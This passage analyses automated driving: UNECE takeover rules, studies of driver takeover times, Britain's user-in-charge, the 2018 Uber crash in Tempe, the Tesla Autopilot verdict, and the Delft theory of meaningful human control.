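When a takeover is predictable, such as when the driver's exit is coming up, the car has to call her early enough that it could still stop before the exit if she ignored it. Otherwise, it calls her as soon as it detects a problem such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling off a lorry, or a fault that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

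The request begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a brief jab of the brakes. The car's own screens stop showing the film immediately, but the car has no control over a paperback or a phone in her hand.

The system continues to drive while it waits for the driver to take over. If she doesn't respond, it begins what UNECE calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, which takes the car to a minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the request, but it may begin at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

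During the manoeuvre the hazard lights flash and the car is meant to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, less than half the rate assumed for emergency braking in the Ford calculations. A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres each second, or 361 metres in ten seconds, and then needs 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4), or 163 metres, to stop at that rate.

| Stage | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
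| First 4 seconds, by which time the warning must escalate | 67 m | 106 m | 144 m |
| First 10 seconds, before the stop normally begins | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a halt at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 87 m | 163 m |
| Total if nobody responds | about 200 m | about 350 m | about 520 m |

If the driver ignores a request to take over at 130 km/h, the car travels for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre before it stops, assuming it holds its speed for the first ten seconds. The regulation allows it to slow down sooner.

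The car would sometimes have to brake before the driver responds. Suppose its sensors first detect a closed lane 250 metres ahead at 130 km/h. The car needs 163 metres to stop gently, which leaves 87 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before it must start braking. The regulation covers this case by requiring the system to stop for a blocked lane whether or not the driver has responded. A driver who needs eight seconds to look up and understand the closure should find the car already slowing down.

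Stopping can also be dangerous. The Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio was standing in the centre lane of a motorway at night. UNECE requires the car to choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk, and any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a hard shoulder. But if there is no shoulder or traffic blocks the way, the car may still stop in its lane, and drivers approaching from behind with partial automation then have to notice it.

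The driver can take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. After a request to take over, she only needs to take hold of the wheel while the car confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning her head towards the driving task. The system may weaken or suppress her input if that input would cause an imminent collision.

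Once the system switches off, the car must not drop into partial automation by itself. Some steering help may fade out gradually, and emergency braking stays available, but the driver otherwise goes from reading to full manual driving in one step.

### How quickly drivers take over

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected mean times from 129 studies of partial or higher automation. The more than 500 means averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20. In 2.7 seconds, a car travels 45 metres at 60 km/h and 98 metres at 130 km/h.

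Zhang and colleagues analysed this variation in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a phone, so the simulator and the definition of takeover stayed the same. They also looked for correlations across studies and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of evidence. If a factor matters in all three analyses, its effect is unlikely to come from one laboratory's methods.

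In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request included sound or vibration. They also responded sooner if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

The effect of urgency makes the 2.7 seconds hard to interpret. A driver who sees a crash coming grabs the wheel, while one with plenty of time may finish what she is doing first, so a long takeover time can mean that she could not respond faster or that she saw no need to. The effect of earlier takeovers is more worrying for private cars. An experiment may give a driver several takeover requests in an hour, but an owner whose car rarely issues one gets little of that practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

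The mean takeover time can also be short even when some drivers are very slow. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 drivers in 100 take over in 2 seconds and the other five take 16. The average is 2.7 seconds, yet five drivers are still reading when the car starts its emergency stop. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the 2019 team, warn that individual times could be much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

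Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rose together. A task that slows the typical driver therefore also tends to widen the differences between drivers, and the slowest are likely to lose more time than the average suggests. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a simulator experiment with no emergency. Some of those drivers would have exceeded the ten seconds in Regulation 157, although they had little reason to hurry.

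Touching the controls is only the start of taking over. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis measured takeover time but not takeover quality. A driver can grip the wheel within two seconds without knowing whether there is a motorcycle beside her. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation, during which a car at 130 km/h travels more than a kilometre.

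The attentiveness test in Regulation 157 doesn't close this gap, because a driver can pass it a moment after looking up. If a system hands over control as soon as she holds the wheel and looks ahead, she may still be working out which lane she is in. She might do better to leave the system on for a few more seconds while she checks the mirrors.

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a more recent meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies what drivers were doing before the takeover request by its visual, auditory, physical and mental demands. Reading a novel occupies the eyes, hands and mind, while listening to a podcast leaves the eyes and hands free. Drivers can blink and move their heads during either activity, so the car may classify them as equally available even though the reader is much less ready to drive.

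### Regulation 171 and the car that starts its own manoeuvres

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance, so the driver must supervise throughout. UNECE acknowledges that drivers tend to supervise less as systems improve, and that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

UNECE has nonetheless widened what these systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes amendments, in force since September 2025, that let the system start manoeuvres itself and operate for periods without reminding the driver to hold the wheel. The car can begin to overtake without the driver's confirmation. According to Futurium's *Who Is in Control*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, the system must give at least three seconds' notice before the car moves sideways, and the driver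 must be able to reject the manoeuvre.

The driver has three seconds to notice the signal, check the next lane and decide whether to object. At 130 km/h, the car travels 108 metres in that time. She can still override the system after the car starts to move over, but by then she is correcting a manoeuvre in traffic. Because not objecting counts as approval, a driver who isn't paying attention approves every lane change.

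A further set of amendments extends these powers. Cars may start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel everywhere else, including in cities, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. ETSC objected when UNECE's working party endorsed the amendments in January. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, called it "a recipe for disaster" to make people monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

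Governments had doubts too. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* record that China's representative asked at the January meeting whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before expanding them. Norway's representative asked a similar question and worried that the new capabilities brought assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added uses and was not meant to repair safety defects in the previous one, which did not address whether the earlier versions had been evaluated. The amendments passed in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

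Under the two regulations, the more capable system makes the driver's work easier until the handover but makes the handover itself harder. A driver using the less capable system must pay constant attention, so if she has done so, she already knows where the other cars are when it fails. With the more capable system, she has almost nothing to do until it signals her to take over, and then she has to work out where the other cars are within seconds.

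Regulation 157 compensates for the harder handover by making the driver's response less critical. If she fails to take over, a system that can handle its whole operating domain stops the car. A car approved under Regulation 171 also has to stop when its driver ignores its warnings, but its system may never recognise the hazard that needed her attention. Missing a handover is therefore safer under Regulation 157, provided the car can do what its approval requires.

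### The British user-in-charge

A driver who may look away can hardly be held responsible for what the car does in the meantime. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives her a new legal role, the user-in-charge, defined as a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is on.

The user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. If the system speeds, the authorities can fine the authorised self-driving entity, the company that takes responsibility for the system, or withdraw its authorisation. The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard very close to the one in Regulation 157.

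She must still make sure the car is insured and be fit to drive in case she has to take over. If she hasn't taken over by the end of the transition period after a takeover request, she loses her immunity and can be prosecuted as a driver. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

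The Act makes it much clearer who is responsible for the car, which reduces the risk of a responsibility gap, but it can disadvantage users who respond promptly. A user who grips the wheel after three seconds takes on a driver's liability, perhaps before she has understood the road ahead, while one who keeps reading stays immune until the transition period ends. Whether the immunity is fair to prompt users will depend on the length of that period and on how courts treat the first seconds after a handover.

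None of this helps British motorists yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. As of 2025, the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

### Drive Pilot and the case for skipping a level

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the best-known system for this kind of driver, received German approval under Regulation 157 in 2021, and later versions worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. Carscoops reported that the American version was limited to 60 km/h. It was available only in California and Nevada, on the S-Class saloon and the electric EQS. Its owners could watch a film in a traffic jam but had to drive once the jam cleared.

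Mercedes-Benz has since stopped offering Drive Pilot, at least for now. In January, electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported the pause. The company left the system out of the revised S-Class and told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation and the system's value to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and supplier changes.

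Critics of conditional automation argue that manufacturers should skip it, because a person who has stopped watching the road is poorly prepared to take over in an emergency, however loud the car's alert. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, reached this view after filming employees who tested an early motorway system. In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that some of them had napped at the wheel, and that the project had dropped features that relied on a person to take over.

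There is also an engineering argument for making the car fully driverless. A car that can bring itself safely to a stop whenever its driver fails to respond already has much of what driverless operation needs. The manufacturer has paid for backup steering, braking and power systems, but the buyer must still stay awake at the wheel.

Manufacturers reply that "finishing the job" is much harder than the phrase suggests. A Level 3 car can hand over to a person when it reaches the edge of its domain, while a driverless car has to handle the situation itself or stop, and frequent stops would make it useless to its owner and a hazard to others. Mercedes-Benz also regards the levels as steps in one programme. It told WardsAuto that the sensors and computers in its new partial automation system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can support a later Level 3 system once the company adds backup steering, braking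 and power. It is planning a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, about the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows, and is also testing a robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

The critics are right that a takeover request is a weak safety measure if the car depends on the driver responding. Their argument is less persuasive for a car that doesn't, because the request then mainly avoids an awkward stop. A manufacturer could show whether a given model depends on the driver by publishing how often drivers miss requests and where the cars then stop.

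Skipping Level 3 can also mean going back to Level 2 rather than ahead to Level 4, as it has for buyers of the new S-Class. MB.Drive Assist Pro can change lanes and navigate city traffic, which Drive Pilot never did, but the driver has to watch it constantly. Drive Pilot let drivers stop supervising in a traffic jam, and the car was designed to stop by itself if they didn't respond to a request to take over.

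In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A companion proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already had approval under the new rules. A carmaker could then seek approval for a motorway system as one feature of a wider automated driving system.

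## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and who answers for a failure of oversight

Companies developing driverless cars usually test them on public roads while the software still makes mistakes. They have commonly paid a safety operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when the software fails. The job resembles supervising partial automation, except that the operator does it for a whole shift and the employer decides how the work is done.

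On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with such a car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the operator did. Uber's software from that time is now only of historical interest, but people still argue over who should answer for such a crash.

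### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber intended its driving system to drive mapped routes by itself, at Level 4 automation. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the crash.

To avoid her, the software also had to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions.

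| Time to impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
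| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have had to keep that classification long enough to infer her path from her movement, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that it no longer could. Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, the software could brake hard only if that would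 prevent the crash altogether. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and the software planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The late prediction probably mattered more than the one-second wait, even though the wait looks like the worst of these design choices. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and increased the force at the permitted rate, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. A correct prediction two seconds earlier would have let the car stop with about half the force it was allowed to use.

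### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her personal phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. Her final look began six seconds before impact, just before the software first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

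Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's software was distracting her. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the claim.

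An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The road had street lighting and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

That figure seems too cautious, because it subtracts the braking time from the time to impact, as if the car kept its full speed while braking. At 44 mph, with the 0.92 g of braking that police found possible on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. At full speed it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so an operator had about 2.8 seconds after the curve to start braking. Vasquez looked up at about the moment it became too late to stop.

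Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Before the crash itself, she got 0.2 seconds' warning, compared with the usual ten seconds under Regulation 157.

### How Vasquez became the last safeguard

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, gave both jobs to one operator and used the change to run more cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or object to phone use. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

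Uber also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test also found that the car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

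Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the videos of their operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, so it knew about the problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

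Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they routinely met real ones. Yet the software Uber was testing did not account for jaywalking. With the Volvo's automatic braking turned off, Uber relied on the operator's attention to avoid hitting jaywalkers.

### The charges

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

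Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was only a matter of time, NHPR reported.

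Uber faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and suspended testing everywhere for nine months, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes on the responsibility. But a machine that learns changes the rules it acts on, so at some point neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Blaming either would be unfair, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

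The crash only partly fits this argument. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within a few seconds, but Uber's engineers knew that it would misclassify some objects. People also chose to have the software ignore an object's history after each reclassification, make no allowance for jaywalkers and delay braking. They could have predicted the effects of those choices, and Uber reversed all three after the crash.

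Several people had enough knowledge and control to answer for part of the crash, so it does not leave a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Meaningful human control requires that the car's behaviour be traceable to someone, and these people's knowledge and control bear on whether it was.

Philosophers have since extended the term to cases where it is unclear, before any harm occurs, who has the duty to prevent it. The Tempe crash comes closer to this kind of gap. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in the field. The federal regulator oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers, but neither fully covers a test car with an operator. Uber or the state could have corrected these organisational failures without understanding the software any better.

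### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the usual problem is that the wrong person gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors and neglected how the automation had shaped those errors.

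Much about the Tempe crash supports her argument. Vasquez did not choose to work alone, turn off the Volvo's automatic braking or suppress the alert, yet she was the only person convicted. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. But it addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona and other institutions, which had more power to prevent another crash.

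But Elish's claim is about people with little control, and Vasquez had some. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in that situation. An operator watching the road would have had more than two seconds, so she would not have needed to respond instantly. Vasquez also controlled whether she looked at a phone, and Uber's rules forbade doing so.

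The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and one of its members noted that she had completed the route 73 times. Complacency can explain why she expected nothing to happen, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a programme, which began a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Starting the stream was a decision, unlike the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge thought inevitable.

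Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame. The idea of a moral crumple zone better describes the fact that no one else was held criminally responsible. It is unclear from Polk's letter whether the obstacle to prosecution was the evidence or the difficulty of convicting a company, so it is hard to say whether the law worked as intended.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green extends the criticism from individual accidents to the rules that require oversight. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices, and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also argues that the requirement makes matters worse, because it shifts responsibility to the overseer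 and reassures the public, which lets agencies adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

Arizona's rules are a good example of what worried Green, though he was not writing about cars. Less than three weeks before the crash, the governor ordered companies that tested cars with nobody inside to file a statement declaring, among other things, that the car could reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to file one, so Uber didn't. The state treated the operator's presence as a safeguard without asking whether she could do the job.

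He proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit both to public review. Under a similar rule, before removing the second operator, Uber would have needed evidence that one could stay attentive alone, which it could have collected with the cameras it already had.

Uber's unfinished software would have been more dangerous without an operator in the car, and Green's argument gives no reason to remove her. It supports restricting the tests to what the software and operator can safely handle together. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips are weak evidence of good supervision, since an operator can ignore the road on any trip where nothing goes wrong.

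### Whether better supervision works

Defenders of using safety operators can reply that the Tempe crash shows only what happens when a company supervises its operators badly. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. When the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and tested at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

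The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but gave no figures on whether operators paid more attention or had fewer crashes. Any improvement would have been hard to attribute to one change, because Uber changed the software, the speed and the supervision at the same time.

The crash suggests that monitoring matters more than training. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and the NTSB found that a lack of knowledge or experience played no part. An alert three seconds into her last look away from the road would have come three seconds before impact. With the two-second reaction time used for the Ford crashes, she would have started braking one second before impact and hit Herzberg at about 13 mph. An alert after five seconds, Ford's limit, would have come too late. Monitoring would have helped more if it had reported the earlier 26.5-second look to a supervisor,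 who could have ended the trip 23 minutes before the crash.

A trained and monitored operator can plausibly do the job, but the evidence is mostly indirect and applies poorly to private motorists, who have no supervisor to take them off the road.

### Benavides v. Tesla and the meaning of "software error"

A later civil case divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

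In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the trade site Electrek. The jury could blame the driver for reaching for his phone and still hold Tesla responsible. The criminal court in Vasquez's case could not divide the blame this way, because it had to decide only about her. Since most of the award against Tesla was punitive, the total depended mainly on how badly the jury thought the company had behaved, and much less on its share of the fault.

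Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

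The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

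The manufacturers' argument is weakest where a company can foresee a driver's recklessness and easily discourage it. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones, and carmakers have known for years that drivers using partial automation look away from the road. The argument is stronger where the driver ignored clear warnings that would have stopped most people.

At a Senate hearing on self-driving cars in February 2026, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company would accept responsibility for any "software error" that caused an incident, much as a driver does for a mistake (SlashGear, *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, makes a named company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself.

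What Moravy's promise covers depends on what counts as a software error. Uber's system reported no faults on the night it killed Herzberg. It waited a second and then did not brake hard, which is how its engineers had designed it. If "software error" means only a malfunction, a company could keep this promise and still owe nothing for a crash like the one in Tempe.

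## The Delft account of meaningful human control and its tests

The courts in the Uber and Tesla cases had to decide who was to blame after someone had died. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted designers to address that question in advance by building systems that stay under the control of people who can answer for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets out two conditions that such a system must meet.

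The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaign groups such as Article 36 argued that people must keep meaningful control over lethal force. Many governments agreed, but nobody had worked out in detail what engineers or lawmakers would have to do to ensure it.

### Fischer and Ravizza on responsibility

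The Delft account starts from a theory of ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. For her to have this control, the process that led her to act must respond to reasons, so that she would usually recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. The process must also be her own, which means she accepts that it affects the world and that others may judge her for the effects.

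Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could easily rescue. He knows he should go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. He lacks guidance control because the process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to a strong reason. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's, so the process behind her behaviour isn't her own.

This theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. For Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility depends on how the decision process works, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this process can include machines as well as a human mind. If responsibility depended instead on a special human power of free choice, handing a decision to a computer might automatically remove it.

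### The tracking and tracing conditions

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It applies however much software and equipment separates people from the system's effects. The system must also detect the facts that those reasons depend on, since a car can't respond to the need to avoid a cyclist it hasn't detected.

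Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, Nozick thought that a person's belief tracks the truth when she would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Similarly, a system tracks a reason when it acts on that reason if the reason applies and would behave differently if the reason didn't apply.

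A system can therefore get good results without tracking the right thing. In one experiment, an image classifier correctly told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's software in Tempe had a comparable fault. It did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the reason not to hit someone is the same wherever they cross.

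The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver is too impaired to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

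The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets both parts, so there is a responsibility gap. BlueCruise may have had a similar gap, since Ford knew about the 65 mph threshold that its manual left out. There was a gap if nobody at Ford who knew about the threshold also accepted responsibility for its effects.

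A system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. If a taxi company deliberately programs its cars to speed, the cars track the company's reasons and the managers can answer for the result. The speeding is still wrong, but meaningful control makes it possible to blame the managers fairly.

### Steering without control, and control without steering

Being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. A person may be unable to influence the parts of the process that matter, or may lack the information or the mental capacity to respond well. For example, a driver who has just taken over from the system may not have noticed the motorcycle beside her, so her steering cannot respond to the strongest reason she has.

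A vehicle can also be under meaningful human control when nobody is steering it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can change the road as well as the vehicle, for instance by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. Suppose a city runs a driverless shuttle that cannot recognise cyclists, on a fenced road that cyclists cannot enter. The manager knows that the shuttle cannot recognise them, inspects the fence and accepts that she would have to answer for a collision. The shuttle then plausibly meets both conditions. If the fence falls down and she keeps the shuttle running, it no longer tracks the reason to avoid cyclists, though responsibility still traces to her.

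It is less certain whether real organisations can achieve this. The legal scholar Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control over autonomous weapons even if nobody approves each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance in this way, but they doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough, and a procedure that makes commanders responsible doesn't give them that understanding.

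### One lane change and three sets of reasons

The woman on her way to the hospital is now in a driverless car, stuck behind a lorry at 90 km/h. She is late and wants to overtake. A motorcyclist is approaching in the next lane at 126 km/h, 30 metres behind her car. The regulator's rule, invented for this example, allows a lane change only if nobody behind has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.

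The motorcyclist is gaining 10 metres each second. If the car moves over at its present speed and he takes a second to react, he has 20 metres left in which to slow to the car's speed, so he must brake at 10² ÷ (2 × 20), or 2.5 metres per second squared. The lane change is legal, but he would much rather not have to brake for her. If the car waits, he will draw level in three seconds, and it can probably move out a couple of seconds later.

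To test whether the car tracks these reasons, a designer could change one at a time. If there were no motorcycle, the car should overtake. If the passenger said she was in no hurry, it could stay behind the lorry. If the road were wet, it should wait even though the rule permits overtaking, because the rule exists to prevent crashes and hard braking is riskier in the wet. If the car waited in every case because its software never overtakes lorries, then it was right to wait for the motorcyclist only by accident.

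The tracing condition applies to the people who design, operate or use the system. Suppose an engineer knows that the rear sensors sometimes miss motorcycles in heavy spray, but believes that the operations manager decides when it is safe to drive. The manager accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about this problem. Neither of them meets the condition, and neither does the passenger, because she knows nothing about the sensors.

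Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human ones but do not say in general whose should count. They propose that a car always obey the traffic rules set by a public authority. It should also follow some unwritten conventions that protect road users' interests, but not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of the rules. In this example the rule permits both choices, but the usual courtesy of not making others brake favours waiting.

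The motorcyclist's safety should generally take priority over the passenger's convenience. He gains nothing from her trip and hasn't agreed to any extra risk, while waiting delays her by a few seconds. Her reasons should still decide where the car goes and when, and how fast it drives within safe limits. If she were having a heart attack, she would have a much stronger reason to hurry, but a car with no way to learn this could not track that reason.

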